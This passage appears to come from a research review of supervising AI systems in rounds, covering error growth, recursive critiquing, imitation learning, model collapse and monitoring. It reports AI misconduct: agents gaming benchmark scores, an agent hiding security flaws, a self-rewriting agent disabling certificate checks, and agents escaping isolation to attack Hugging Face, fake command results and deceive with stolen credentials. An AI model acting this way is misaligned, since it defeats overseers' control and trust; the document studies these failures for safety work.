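The formula also leaves out dependence between rounds. In the two-round example, each round succeeds 76% of the time, so the chain succeeds 57.7% of the time if failures are independent. It would succeed 76% of the time if the failures always occurred together and 52% of the time if they never did. Dependence also affects the best number of rounds, so nobody can conclude that two is best without knowing how failures in one round affect the next. If all the failures in a chain coincided, its chance of success would equal that of a single round, and adding rounds would keep improving it, up to a limit of 91%.

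### Step size when one model trains the next

In experiments on weak-to-strong generalization, the student from one round can teach the next, although none of the models is trying to evade an overseer. Burns and colleagues found that small steps in capability between rounds helped in chess, where students had learned poorly from much weaker teachers, but made little or no difference on their other tasks.

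A comparison by Uzunoğlu and colleagues helps separate two possible benefits of a chain. With filtered labels, their 14-billion-parameter model scored 44.1% when it learned directly from the smallest model, 46.1% when it learned in one step from an 8-billion-parameter model that had not been through the chain, and 48.2% at the end of the chain. About half of the chain's advantage therefore seems to come from having a teacher closer in size, and the rest from the training that teacher received in earlier rounds. The formula used by Engels and colleagues leaves out this second benefit because it predicts an overseer's skill from its general ability alone.

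*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) also reports larger gains when the teacher and student were closer in size. A student with 7 billion parameters improved more with a teacher of its own size than with one of 1.5 billion. But the student's size also mattered. A 7-billion student gained more from a 3-billion teacher than a 3-billion student gained from a 1.5-billion teacher, although each student was about twice its teacher's size. Developers therefore can't choose a step size from the ratio of the models' sizes alone.

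### Extra levels of checking within a round

Developers can also keep the number of rounds the same and make each one more reliable. In the two-round example, halving each round's failure rate raises the chance of success from 57.7% to 77%, which is more than any change in the number of rounds could achieve. One way to make rounds more reliable might be to verify the checks used in them.

*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether judging a critique is easier than writing one. A long proof is hard to review, but a critique of it may already have picked out the steps that matter. The researchers gave 32 graduates 64 multiple-choice questions in each of five subjects. A critic read two people's answers to a question and gave a verdict. At the second level, another person read both answers and two such critiques. Two subjects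 had a third level, where a person also read two second-level critiques.

More levels take more work. A third-level verdict takes about as much effort as seven separate answers, so Wen and colleagues compared each level with majority votes that took the same effort.

| Subject | One answer | Critique | Second level | Third level | Best vote for the same effort as the highest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
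| English exam | 49.1% | 58.1% | 60.9% | 67.2% | 63.3% |
| School mathematics | 66.3% | 82.5% | 90.6% | 93.8% | 91.2% |
| Chinese reading | 71.6% | 78.7% | 84.4% | Not tested | 84.4% |
| Figure puzzles | 65.0% | 75.0% | 79.7% | Not tested | 78.1% |
| Civil service exam | 69.7% | 84.4% | 85.9% | Not tested | 84.9% |

Accuracy rose at every level, but most of the improvement disappears in comparison with the best vote. One question is worth about 1.6 percentage points, so in the last three subjects the second level beat voting by at most one question, and the third level beat it by two or three. These results are encouraging, but the leads are too small to show that each further level is worth adding.

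The same people then judged answers and critiques from two Qwen models on harder questions, which the models answered better than they did.

| Subject and model | People alone | Model alone | People judging answers | People at the second level | People at the third level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7-billion model | 43.8% | 46.1% | 53.1% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
| Mathematics, 72-billion model | 43.8% | 63.3% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 65.6% |
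| English, 7-billion model | 34.4% | 52.3% | 59.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| English, 72-billion model | 34.4% | 65.6% | 67.2% | 64.1% | 71.9% |

People who judged the models' answers did better than either people or models alone, which supports the basic idea of supervising a more capable system. The case for adding levels is weaker, since accuracy fell between the second and third levels in three of the four tests. People were generally more confident when they had critiques to read, and Wen and colleagues took this to mean the task had become easier. But Recchia and colleagues found that checking an AI model's answers made people more confident even when the answers were wrong, so higher confidence is weak evidence of better judgement.

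Wen and colleagues also removed questions that a model had always answered correctly or always answered wrongly, because identical answers leave a critic nothing to compare. But this removed the model's most consistent mistakes, which are the most likely to survive several rounds of supervision.

In their tests with AI critics, a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters saw two answers to each question. When one was correct and one was wrong, it gave the correct answer 55.5% of the time, only slightly better than a coin toss. When both were wrong, it gave the correct answer 1.1% of the time at the first level of checking, 1.6% at the second and 1.3% at the third. Extra levels therefore have the same weakness as a vote among copies, because a mistake shared by all the inputs almost always gets through.

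These rates also explain why the AI critics achieved so little overall. If each answer had an independent 50% chance of being right, the first critic would be right about 53% of the time. On hard questions, most of the models' improvement came from the first critique, and later levels added little or made the results worse. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) reports that single critiques from weaker models improved stronger models' answers on several kinds of task, but that poor critiques reduced the benefit. Developers who want more reliable rounds may gain more from training better critics than from adding levels.

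### Whether a tower of supervisors can ever be certified

Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that a tower of AI systems, each supervising the one below, can never provide a lasting guarantee of safety, however many levels it has.

The argument starts from Rice's theorem (1953), which concerns properties of what a program does, such as never giving a dangerous answer. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program has the property. Gumbau Mezquita applies this to systems that rewrite their own code. If rewriting can make a safe system unsafe, then under some technical conditions no algorithm can decide for every system whether its next rewrite will change its safety.

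In the tower, the supervisors are also powerful programs that rewrite themselves, so the same result applies to them. No general method can certify that a supervisor will keep supervising correctly. Adding another supervisor above it only moves the problem up a level, and nothing checks the one at the top. Weaker supervisors don't solve the problem either, because if a supervisor examines only a fixed part of a system's behaviour, some possible change to the system will cause harm entirely outside that part.

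The mathematics rules out a method that works for every system, but developers may still be able to establish that a particular system is safe. Similarly, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will eventually stop, yet anyone can prove that a program that counts to ten and then exits will stop. Gumbau Mezquita accepts several such exceptions. Developers can in principle check every state of one fixed, finite system, though this may take far too long, as it would for every position in chess. Limiting a system to a few permitted changes can also avoid the theorem, but makes the system less able to improve itself. And no general theorem can settle whether a particular system ever fails, because that depends on how that system behaves.

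The argument about towers also depends on supervisors that rewrite their own code. Gumbau Mezquita gives a reason why a supervisor has to be as powerful as the system it supervises, but no reason why it has to modify itself. Developers who supervise in rounds can freeze an overseer while it judges the next system. They can also examine that system after training and before they use it, so they don't have to predict whether training will keep it safe. A frozen overseer can still be wrong, so developers need evidence that it judges well, but they can look for that evidence in one fixed system without accounting for everything it might become.

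Most developers would also accept a low risk of failure instead of requiring a certificate that is never wrong. Gumbau Mezquita replies that testing can't guarantee safety either. Even if the set of tests grows after every change, someone could construct a series of systems that pass every test they face but always fail just outside the tested range. This doesn't prove that training is likely to produce such a system, but the possibility matters because training can favour flaws that checks miss.

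The theorem gives no reason to prefer few rounds over many, but it is a good reason not to treat a safety verdict as permanent. Engels and colleagues suggest measuring how long control is likely to last. If developers repeat a chain of oversight at regular intervals, and it fails with probability *p* each time, the chance that it has never failed after *k* repetitions is (1 − p)ᵏ. With a failure rate of 1%, that chance drops to one half after about 69 repetitions. The two-round chain in the earlier example fails 42% of the time, so the chance drops to about one in three after two repetitions.

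## Whether checks against known outcomes stop errors from building up

The best evidence that an overseer judges well comes from cases where people can find out the truth. Developers can run a program, wait to see whether a prediction comes true, or ask an expert who knows the answer. Whether such checks stop errors from building up depends largely on whether they cover the situations where a system makes mistakes. Theorists have worked this out most fully for imitation learning, in which a system learns a task by copying an expert's actions.

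### Mistakes that lead to unfamiliar situations

Suppose a system learns to drive from recordings of a skilled driver. The driver stays near the middle of the lane, so the recordings show little else. If the system drifts to the edge, it faces a view it has never trained on and is more likely to make another mistake. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that the cost of such mistakes can grow with the square of the task's length. Let ε be the system's chance of choosing the wrong action in the situations the expert meets, and let each step cost at most 1. Over T steps, the system's expected cost is then at most

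expert's cost + T²ε.

With T = 100 and ε = 1%, the extra cost can be as high as 100, which means every step goes wrong. The system would average one mistake per run in the expert's situations. If that mistake always came at the first step and the system never recovered, all 100 steps would be wrong. If it instead had a 1% chance of going wrong at each step until its first mistake, and still never recovered, about 37 steps would be wrong on average.

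Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, described a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. Developers let the system drive, record the situations it gets into, and ask the expert what to do in each of them. They add the answers to the training data, retrain the system and repeat. Apart from a small constant, the bound becomes

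expert's cost + uTε,

where ε is now the error rate in the situations the system itself gets into, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover at once, u is 1 and the extra cost in the example falls from as much as 100 to about 1. If the car has gone over a cliff, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than before.

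Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that plain copying, without asking the expert, can also keep total error growing only in proportion to the number of steps, T. The expert must always act the same way in the same situation, and the system must apply one rule at every step and be able to match the expert's rule exactly. Their argument counts whole demonstrations instead of single steps. A few hundred recorded runs will probably expose a rule that departs from the expert's at some point in 1% of runs, so training can discard it. The remaining rules go wrong in only a small share of runs, and the total error in each of those runs is at most T. If the expert acts partly at random, error can again grow with the square of T.

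When systems are supervised in rounds, a system's mistakes affect what comes next, so an error rate measured on the previous round's questions is a poor guide to the next round. DAgger suggests that it is worth checking cases the newest system produces, including those its overseer would never have produced.

But DAgger relies on an expert, such as a driving instructor, who still knows the right action after things have gone wrong. In a late round of supervision, there may be no such expert. Errors also grow differently, because a driver's mistake can spoil at most the rest of one journey, while the error rate in the ten-part chain grows about tenfold per round until most answers are wrong.

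### Training on model-made data

Training each model on its predecessor's output can degrade the models even when no overseer judges that output. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained a series of language models this way. Rare kinds of text disappeared first, and later models produced repetitive or meaningless passages. The damage was much smaller when each round kept a tenth of the original human-written data.

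Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, pointed out that developers usually add model-made data to the data they already have. They found that this kept the error within bounds. A simple example shows why. Suppose each model estimates an average from a batch of data, then generates the next batch around its own estimate, and every batch adds a random error with variance *v*. If each model learns only from the latest batch, the variance after *n* rounds is *nv*. If it learns from every batch so far, the newest one makes up only 1/*n* of the data and adds only *v*/*n*² to the variance. The total is then

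*v*(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²),

which never exceeds about 1.64*v*, however many rounds there are. Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved that errors follow these two patterns in linear regression, a basic method of fitting a straight-line relationship to data.

Keeping the original data works less well against systematic error. If every model also shifts its output by an amount *b* in the same direction, and all the data is kept, the total shift by round *n* is *b*(1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*). This is about 1.9*b* by the tenth round and 4.2*b* by the hundredth, and it keeps growing slowly without limit. Adding new, correct data each round would limit the shift. If this made up a tenth of each round's data and the rest came from the previous model, the shift would settle at 9*b*. If it made up half, the shift would settle at *b*.

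These results depend on errors adding from one round to the next. In the ten-part chain, errors multiply instead, so correcting a random tenth of the labels in each round only reduces the growth from tenfold to about ninefold.

Developers can also filter model-made data or have people choose the best of it. Filtering helped in the chess experiment by Uzunoğlu and colleagues, who had trained the filter on puzzles with known solutions. Without such a check, selection can spread a mistake quickly. Suppose 1% of a model's answers contain an error that reviewers find appealing. For each question, reviewers see two answers and keep the one they prefer, and the next model learns from those they kept. If they always choose an answer with the error when they see one, the error appears in 1 − 0.99², or about 2%, of the selected answers. After five rounds its share is 27%, and after nine it is over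 99%.

A round of clean data may not remove a fault that an earlier round introduced. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* describes an experiment with Hyperagents, a system in which one AI agent rewrites both a second agent and its own procedure for doing so. Some benchmark tasks involved security certificates that no outside authority had vouched for, and the first agent added a permanent instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after more rounds on a clean benchmark. The instruction probably remained because nothing in the clean benchmark penalised skipping the checks.

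### Labels built from simpler answers

When developers have no correct answers to hard problems, they can sometimes build labels from answers to simpler ones. Shin and colleagues began with models trained on correct answers to the simplest problems. In each round, a model solved the parts of a harder problem, and either a fixed rule or the model itself combined the results into a label. The model then trained on these labels and more of the simplest problems.

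Shin and colleagues proved that such labels are more accurate than the model's own direct answers whenever

ε + ξ < direct error rate,

where ε is now the chance that at least one sub-answer is wrong, and ξ is the chance that the rule would give a wrong result even from correct sub-answers. In the first round of the ten-part chain, ε is 9.6% and ξ is zero. The combined labels are therefore an improvement if the current system would get more than 9.6% of the harder questions wrong by answering them directly. Better labels don't guarantee a better model, however. Even with unlimited data and perfect training, the proof guarantees improvement only if the direct error rate is more than twice the label error rate, or about 19% here.

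On the three puzzle tasks, the models kept improving for many rounds. Over 12 rounds, one model progressed from routes through a single room to routes through 13 rooms. Over eight rounds, another progressed from sums of up to seven digits to sums of up to 23 digits. Models that trained on their own direct answers made little or no progress on either task.

Shin and colleagues identified three obstacles to further progress, and each needs a different remedy. If sub-answers are unreliable, developers need a better starting model. If the rule for combining sub-answers is faulty, making them more accurate doesn't help, and developers have to repair the rule or filter out the cases where it fails. If the labels never include a kind of answer that harder problems require, more rounds or a stricter filter won't add it.

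All three obstacles can also limit performance on more realistic tasks. In one test, a Qwen model with 2 billion parameters learned to write chains of text-processing commands. After three rounds, it got 88% of chains right when all their commands had been combined with others in training, but 46% when the commands had appeared only on their own. In another test, models answered questions that required several facts, such as when the person who issued a certain proclamation died. In the first round, only 45% of the combined labels were correct for the smallest model and 65% for the largest. Both models still improved, though the smallest improved least.

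Faulty labels were more useful when training on them was followed by a check on the final answer. Shin and colleagues gave small models strings of letters to transform in five steps. A model that learned only by trial and error never produced a correct answer, so it never earned a reward. Other models first trained briefly on combined labels, only 77% of which were correct, and then improved steadily by trial and error. The labels only had to make correct answers common enough for the reward to reinforce them. Developers could use an unreliable overseer in this way, but they would need a final check that recognises correct answers.

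### Automated research with a score

Safety research can use outcomes in a similar way when researchers have a good measure of the problem. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave AI agents ten such problems, including deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each problem, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed training methods for a small model and saw how each method scored on three to five benchmarks. The agents never saw the test questions, and the researchers also hid one benchmark from them.

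For all ten problems, the best-scoring method improved results on the secret benchmark. According to Anthropic, the agents' methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to perfect performance. The chosen methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. When Chen and colleagues gave agents only one benchmark to improve, the gains didn't carry over, so it mattered that the agents had several.

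The comparison group was 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety, who submitted 30 ideas on seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and overtook it after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents because the participants had up to eight hours to develop an idea but could not test and revise it. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so some of their lead is luck. On three of the seven problems, no human idea both improved safety and passed a check that the model had kept its general abilities. In a separate comparison, agents that started from a human idea did about as well as agents that chose their own direction.

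The agents sometimes tried to raise their scores without finding a better method. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those 39, an agent had rerun a model hoping for a luckier score. None of the 39 became a reported method.

The check on general abilities shows how a fault can pass a test against known answers. On five problems, the best method reduced the model's accuracy at following instructions by 9.5 to 12 percentage points. These losses passed the check because, with 200 test prompts, it could reliably detect only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points. One such loss may be tolerable, but losses of this size could add up over several rounds if developers compared each new system only with its predecessor. They could avoid this by also comparing every system with the first one.

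In an experiment that came close to supervision in rounds, Chen and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its safety training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet found a set of roughly 2,400 training examples that raised the early version's safety score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version. But the score came from Petri, an automated audit in which AI models invent test situations and judge the replies. If those models consistently overlooked some kind of bad behaviour, that behaviour would not lower the score.

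Chen and colleagues studied only measurable failures, partly because Bowkis and colleagues had argued that AI researchers are most dangerous on work that people are bad at judging. Some failures have no benchmark because they are new, or because they were too minor in weaker models for anyone to build one. Others may appear only after days of work, so each test takes longer and an agent can try fewer ideas.

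### Caution that adjusts to observed failures

Developers can also use outcomes while a system is working. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, proposed calibrated collective oversight, which makes a system more cautious after each observed failure. Several weak overseers score every action the system is considering, as well as a safe fallback such as doing nothing. The more an action's scores differ from those of the fallback, the larger its penalty Δ. The procedure then picks the action with the highest value of

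U − λΔ,

where U is how much the system favours the action and λ is the level of caution. If the developers will accept a failure rate of α, they update λ after every action:

λ(next) = λ + η(ℓ − α).

Here ℓ is 1 if the action caused a failure and 0 if it didn't, and η sets how strongly each outcome counts. With α at 5%, one failure raises caution 19 times as much as one success lowers it.

The guarantee follows from adding up these changes. After *n* actions, the average failure rate must equal α plus the total change in λ divided by *n*η. The total change can't be very large, because above some level of caution, λ̄, the procedure always chooses the fallback, which never fails. The failure rate is therefore at most

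α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1)/*n*,

where λ₀ is the starting level of caution. If λ₀ is 0, λ̄ is 3 and η is 0.3, the excess over α is at most 11/*n*, or one percentage point after 1,100 actions. The bound holds even if someone deliberately chooses the hardest possible sequence of situations.

Overman and Bayati tested the method on 300 real software problems. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three solutions to each, and the researchers told it to hide a security flaw in the most thorough one about half the time. Ten copies of a weaker model reviewed the code.

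| Method | Accepted solutions with a planted flaw | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always use the safe fallback | 0% | 12.0% |
| Calibrated, target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Calibrated, target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Calibrated, target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Always use the most thorough solution | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The failure rate stayed close to the target, but the system lost most of the stronger agent's extra ability. In this method, overseers' mistakes mainly make the system less useful. If they can barely tell a harmful action from the fallback, the procedure needs a very high level of caution to block it, which also blocks many good actions. If every overseer gives a harmful action exactly the same score as the fallback, the penalty is zero and no level of caution will block it. The proof assumes this case does not occur.

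The guarantee also depends on reliable reports of whether each action failed. Delays are tolerable, and random mistakes tend to average out. Undetected failures are a much bigger problem, because the update counts each one as a success and lowers caution. If the reports missed half of all failures, a system held to an observed failure rate of 5% would actually fail 10% of the time. If they missed every failure of some kind, limiting the observed rate would not limit how often that kind occurred.

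Developers also need a safe fallback, and some tasks may not have one. Overman and Bayati warn that their method is less suitable for very rare catastrophes because it controls a long-run average. A target of 1% allows about 100 failures in 10,000 actions, and meeting that target would not be enough if one of those failures were irreversible.

### How investigators checked AI reviewers

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation set up a shared message board and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack with a contractor from Redwood Research. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they examined about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, and over 70,000 messages and files. Three people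 could not read all this in the time available, so they relied on agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5% of the agents involved in the attack had run on the same model.

The investigators tested some of the AI reviewers' work against facts they could establish. The records showed when each agent started and finished but not when it took each action, so an AI reviewer helped write software that estimated these times from moments when the agent had seen a clock. The investigators hid about 139,000 of these known times, one at a time, and compared each with the software's estimate from the neighbouring known times. Half the estimates were within about 12 seconds, and 99.8% were within five minutes. This test favoured stretches with many known times, and the worst estimate was about nine hours out. METR therefore also asked OpenAI for the correct times of 20 actions, and the estimates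 for those were close.

They also checked whether they had the records of nearly all the agents involved by asking an AI reviewer to find who had written each of 100 randomly chosen messages. It found the exact action behind 93 and the likely author of six more. An earlier search of a smaller set of records was less reliable. It identified who wrote 3 of 15 messages about the attack, while a more detailed search by OpenAI identified who wrote 6. Without that second search, METR would have underestimated how much of the attack those records covered.

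Other errors were found only because someone asked a different question. One reviewer left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of records. A search for deception missed cases of agents faking the results of their own commands. After finding examples, METR searched specifically for tampering and counted at least 96 successful cases.

Judgements about motive were harder to check. GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a harmless description, and the AI reviewer did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second AI reviewer about the case, it suggested that the first may have overstated the problem. This was even further from the investigators' own view, as one might expect if the two reviewers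 shared a bias. METR didn't notice its reviewers lying but was not confident that it would have.

Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, tested this kind of reading against human labels, using records of earlier AI agents. When the AI auditors were set to raise a false alarm on 5% of innocent records, the best ones caught nearly all the agents that had cheated on a task and about 80% of those that had hidden their abilities. In most of the hidden-ability cases, the truth was known because researchers had told the agents to hide their abilities.

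Those rates are more useful for estimating how common misconduct is than for finding every case. If 100 out of 10,000 agents misbehaved, an auditor with an 80% catch rate would flag 80 of them along with 495 innocent agents, so about six out of seven alarms would be false. People would have to read all 575 flagged records to confirm the 80 real cases, and they would still miss the other 20.

### Where a chain of checks can end

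If one AI system checks another and a third checks the second, the developers must eventually trust something they don't check in the same way. Yin (2026), in *Grading the Graders*, calls this an anchor and argues that its errors must be independent of those of the system under test. A physical measurement or the result of running a program can qualify. A second language model's answer does not, even though it comes from outside the first model, because the two models may go wrong for the same reasons. Researchers have measured overlap between models' mistakes, which supports this requirement.

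Even a reliable check can be applied to the wrong problem. Yin describes a checking program that passed all 42 of its own tests but gave useless verdicts in practice, because the language model whose work it checked had given it the wrong sub-problems. A check may also confirm every answer it receives without revealing that one is missing. For example, substituting 2 into *x*² = 4 confirms that 2 is a solution but does not show that −2 is another.

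Mathematical proof is the strongest check. A proof-checking program accepts a long argument only if every step is valid, so errors don't grow with the number of steps. If a proof backed every sub-answer in the ten-part chain and the result followed logically from them, nine rounds would be as reliable as one. But the program checks only the proof, so if a language model wrote the statement being proved, someone still has to judge whether it means what people wanted. A proof that software admits only authorised users is of little use if the statement defines "authorised" wrongly. Nobody has a formal statement that captures what people mean by a property such as "this system is not scheming", so a program can't yet check a proof of it.

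Developers can also check supervision with questions that only experts can answer. Sandwiching tests like those of Bowman and colleagues use such questions to measure how well non-experts judge with AI help. These tests can't extend beyond what the experts know, and experts may share some mistakes with models that learned from their writing.

Developers would also need many expert answers. If an overseer makes no mistakes on 300 representative questions, developers can be about 95% confident that its error rate is below 1%. The ten-part chain with votes of three fails if all three copies share mistakes on more than one sub-question in 1,200. To be about 95% confident that the rate of shared mistakes is below that level, developers would need about 3,600 questions with no shared mistakes. They would need a new set for each round, because the next system will face different questions.

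Developers can plant known faults instead, such as a hidden security flaw or an instruction to do badly on a test. They can then create as many cases with known answers as their resources allow. The results are informative only if planted faults resemble those that arise naturally, and they may not. Wen, Zhong and colleagues found that a detector that worked on planted flaws largely failed on flaws that had arisen in training.

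Researchers might be able to test the judgement that safety assessments require by showing an overseer the evidence available before an important past experiment, asking what result it expects, and comparing its answer with what happened. For example, a model trained only on text from before 1887 could assess the case for the luminiferous aether without knowing the result of the Michelson–Morley experiment. An overseer that merely repeated the consensus of the time would fail, so this tests independent judgement better than most exams do.

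To test an overseer on recent research, developers would have to make sure it had not already seen the result, either directly or in later work that assumes it. Safety research also has a short history, so it has fewer settled questions than physics, and most of them concern systems much weaker than those developers would want to assess. Tests based on past research can include only mistakes that somebody eventually discovered. Developers could use these tests to measure how often an overseer misses errors of that kind, but would have to guess how often it misses errors that nobody has discovered yet.
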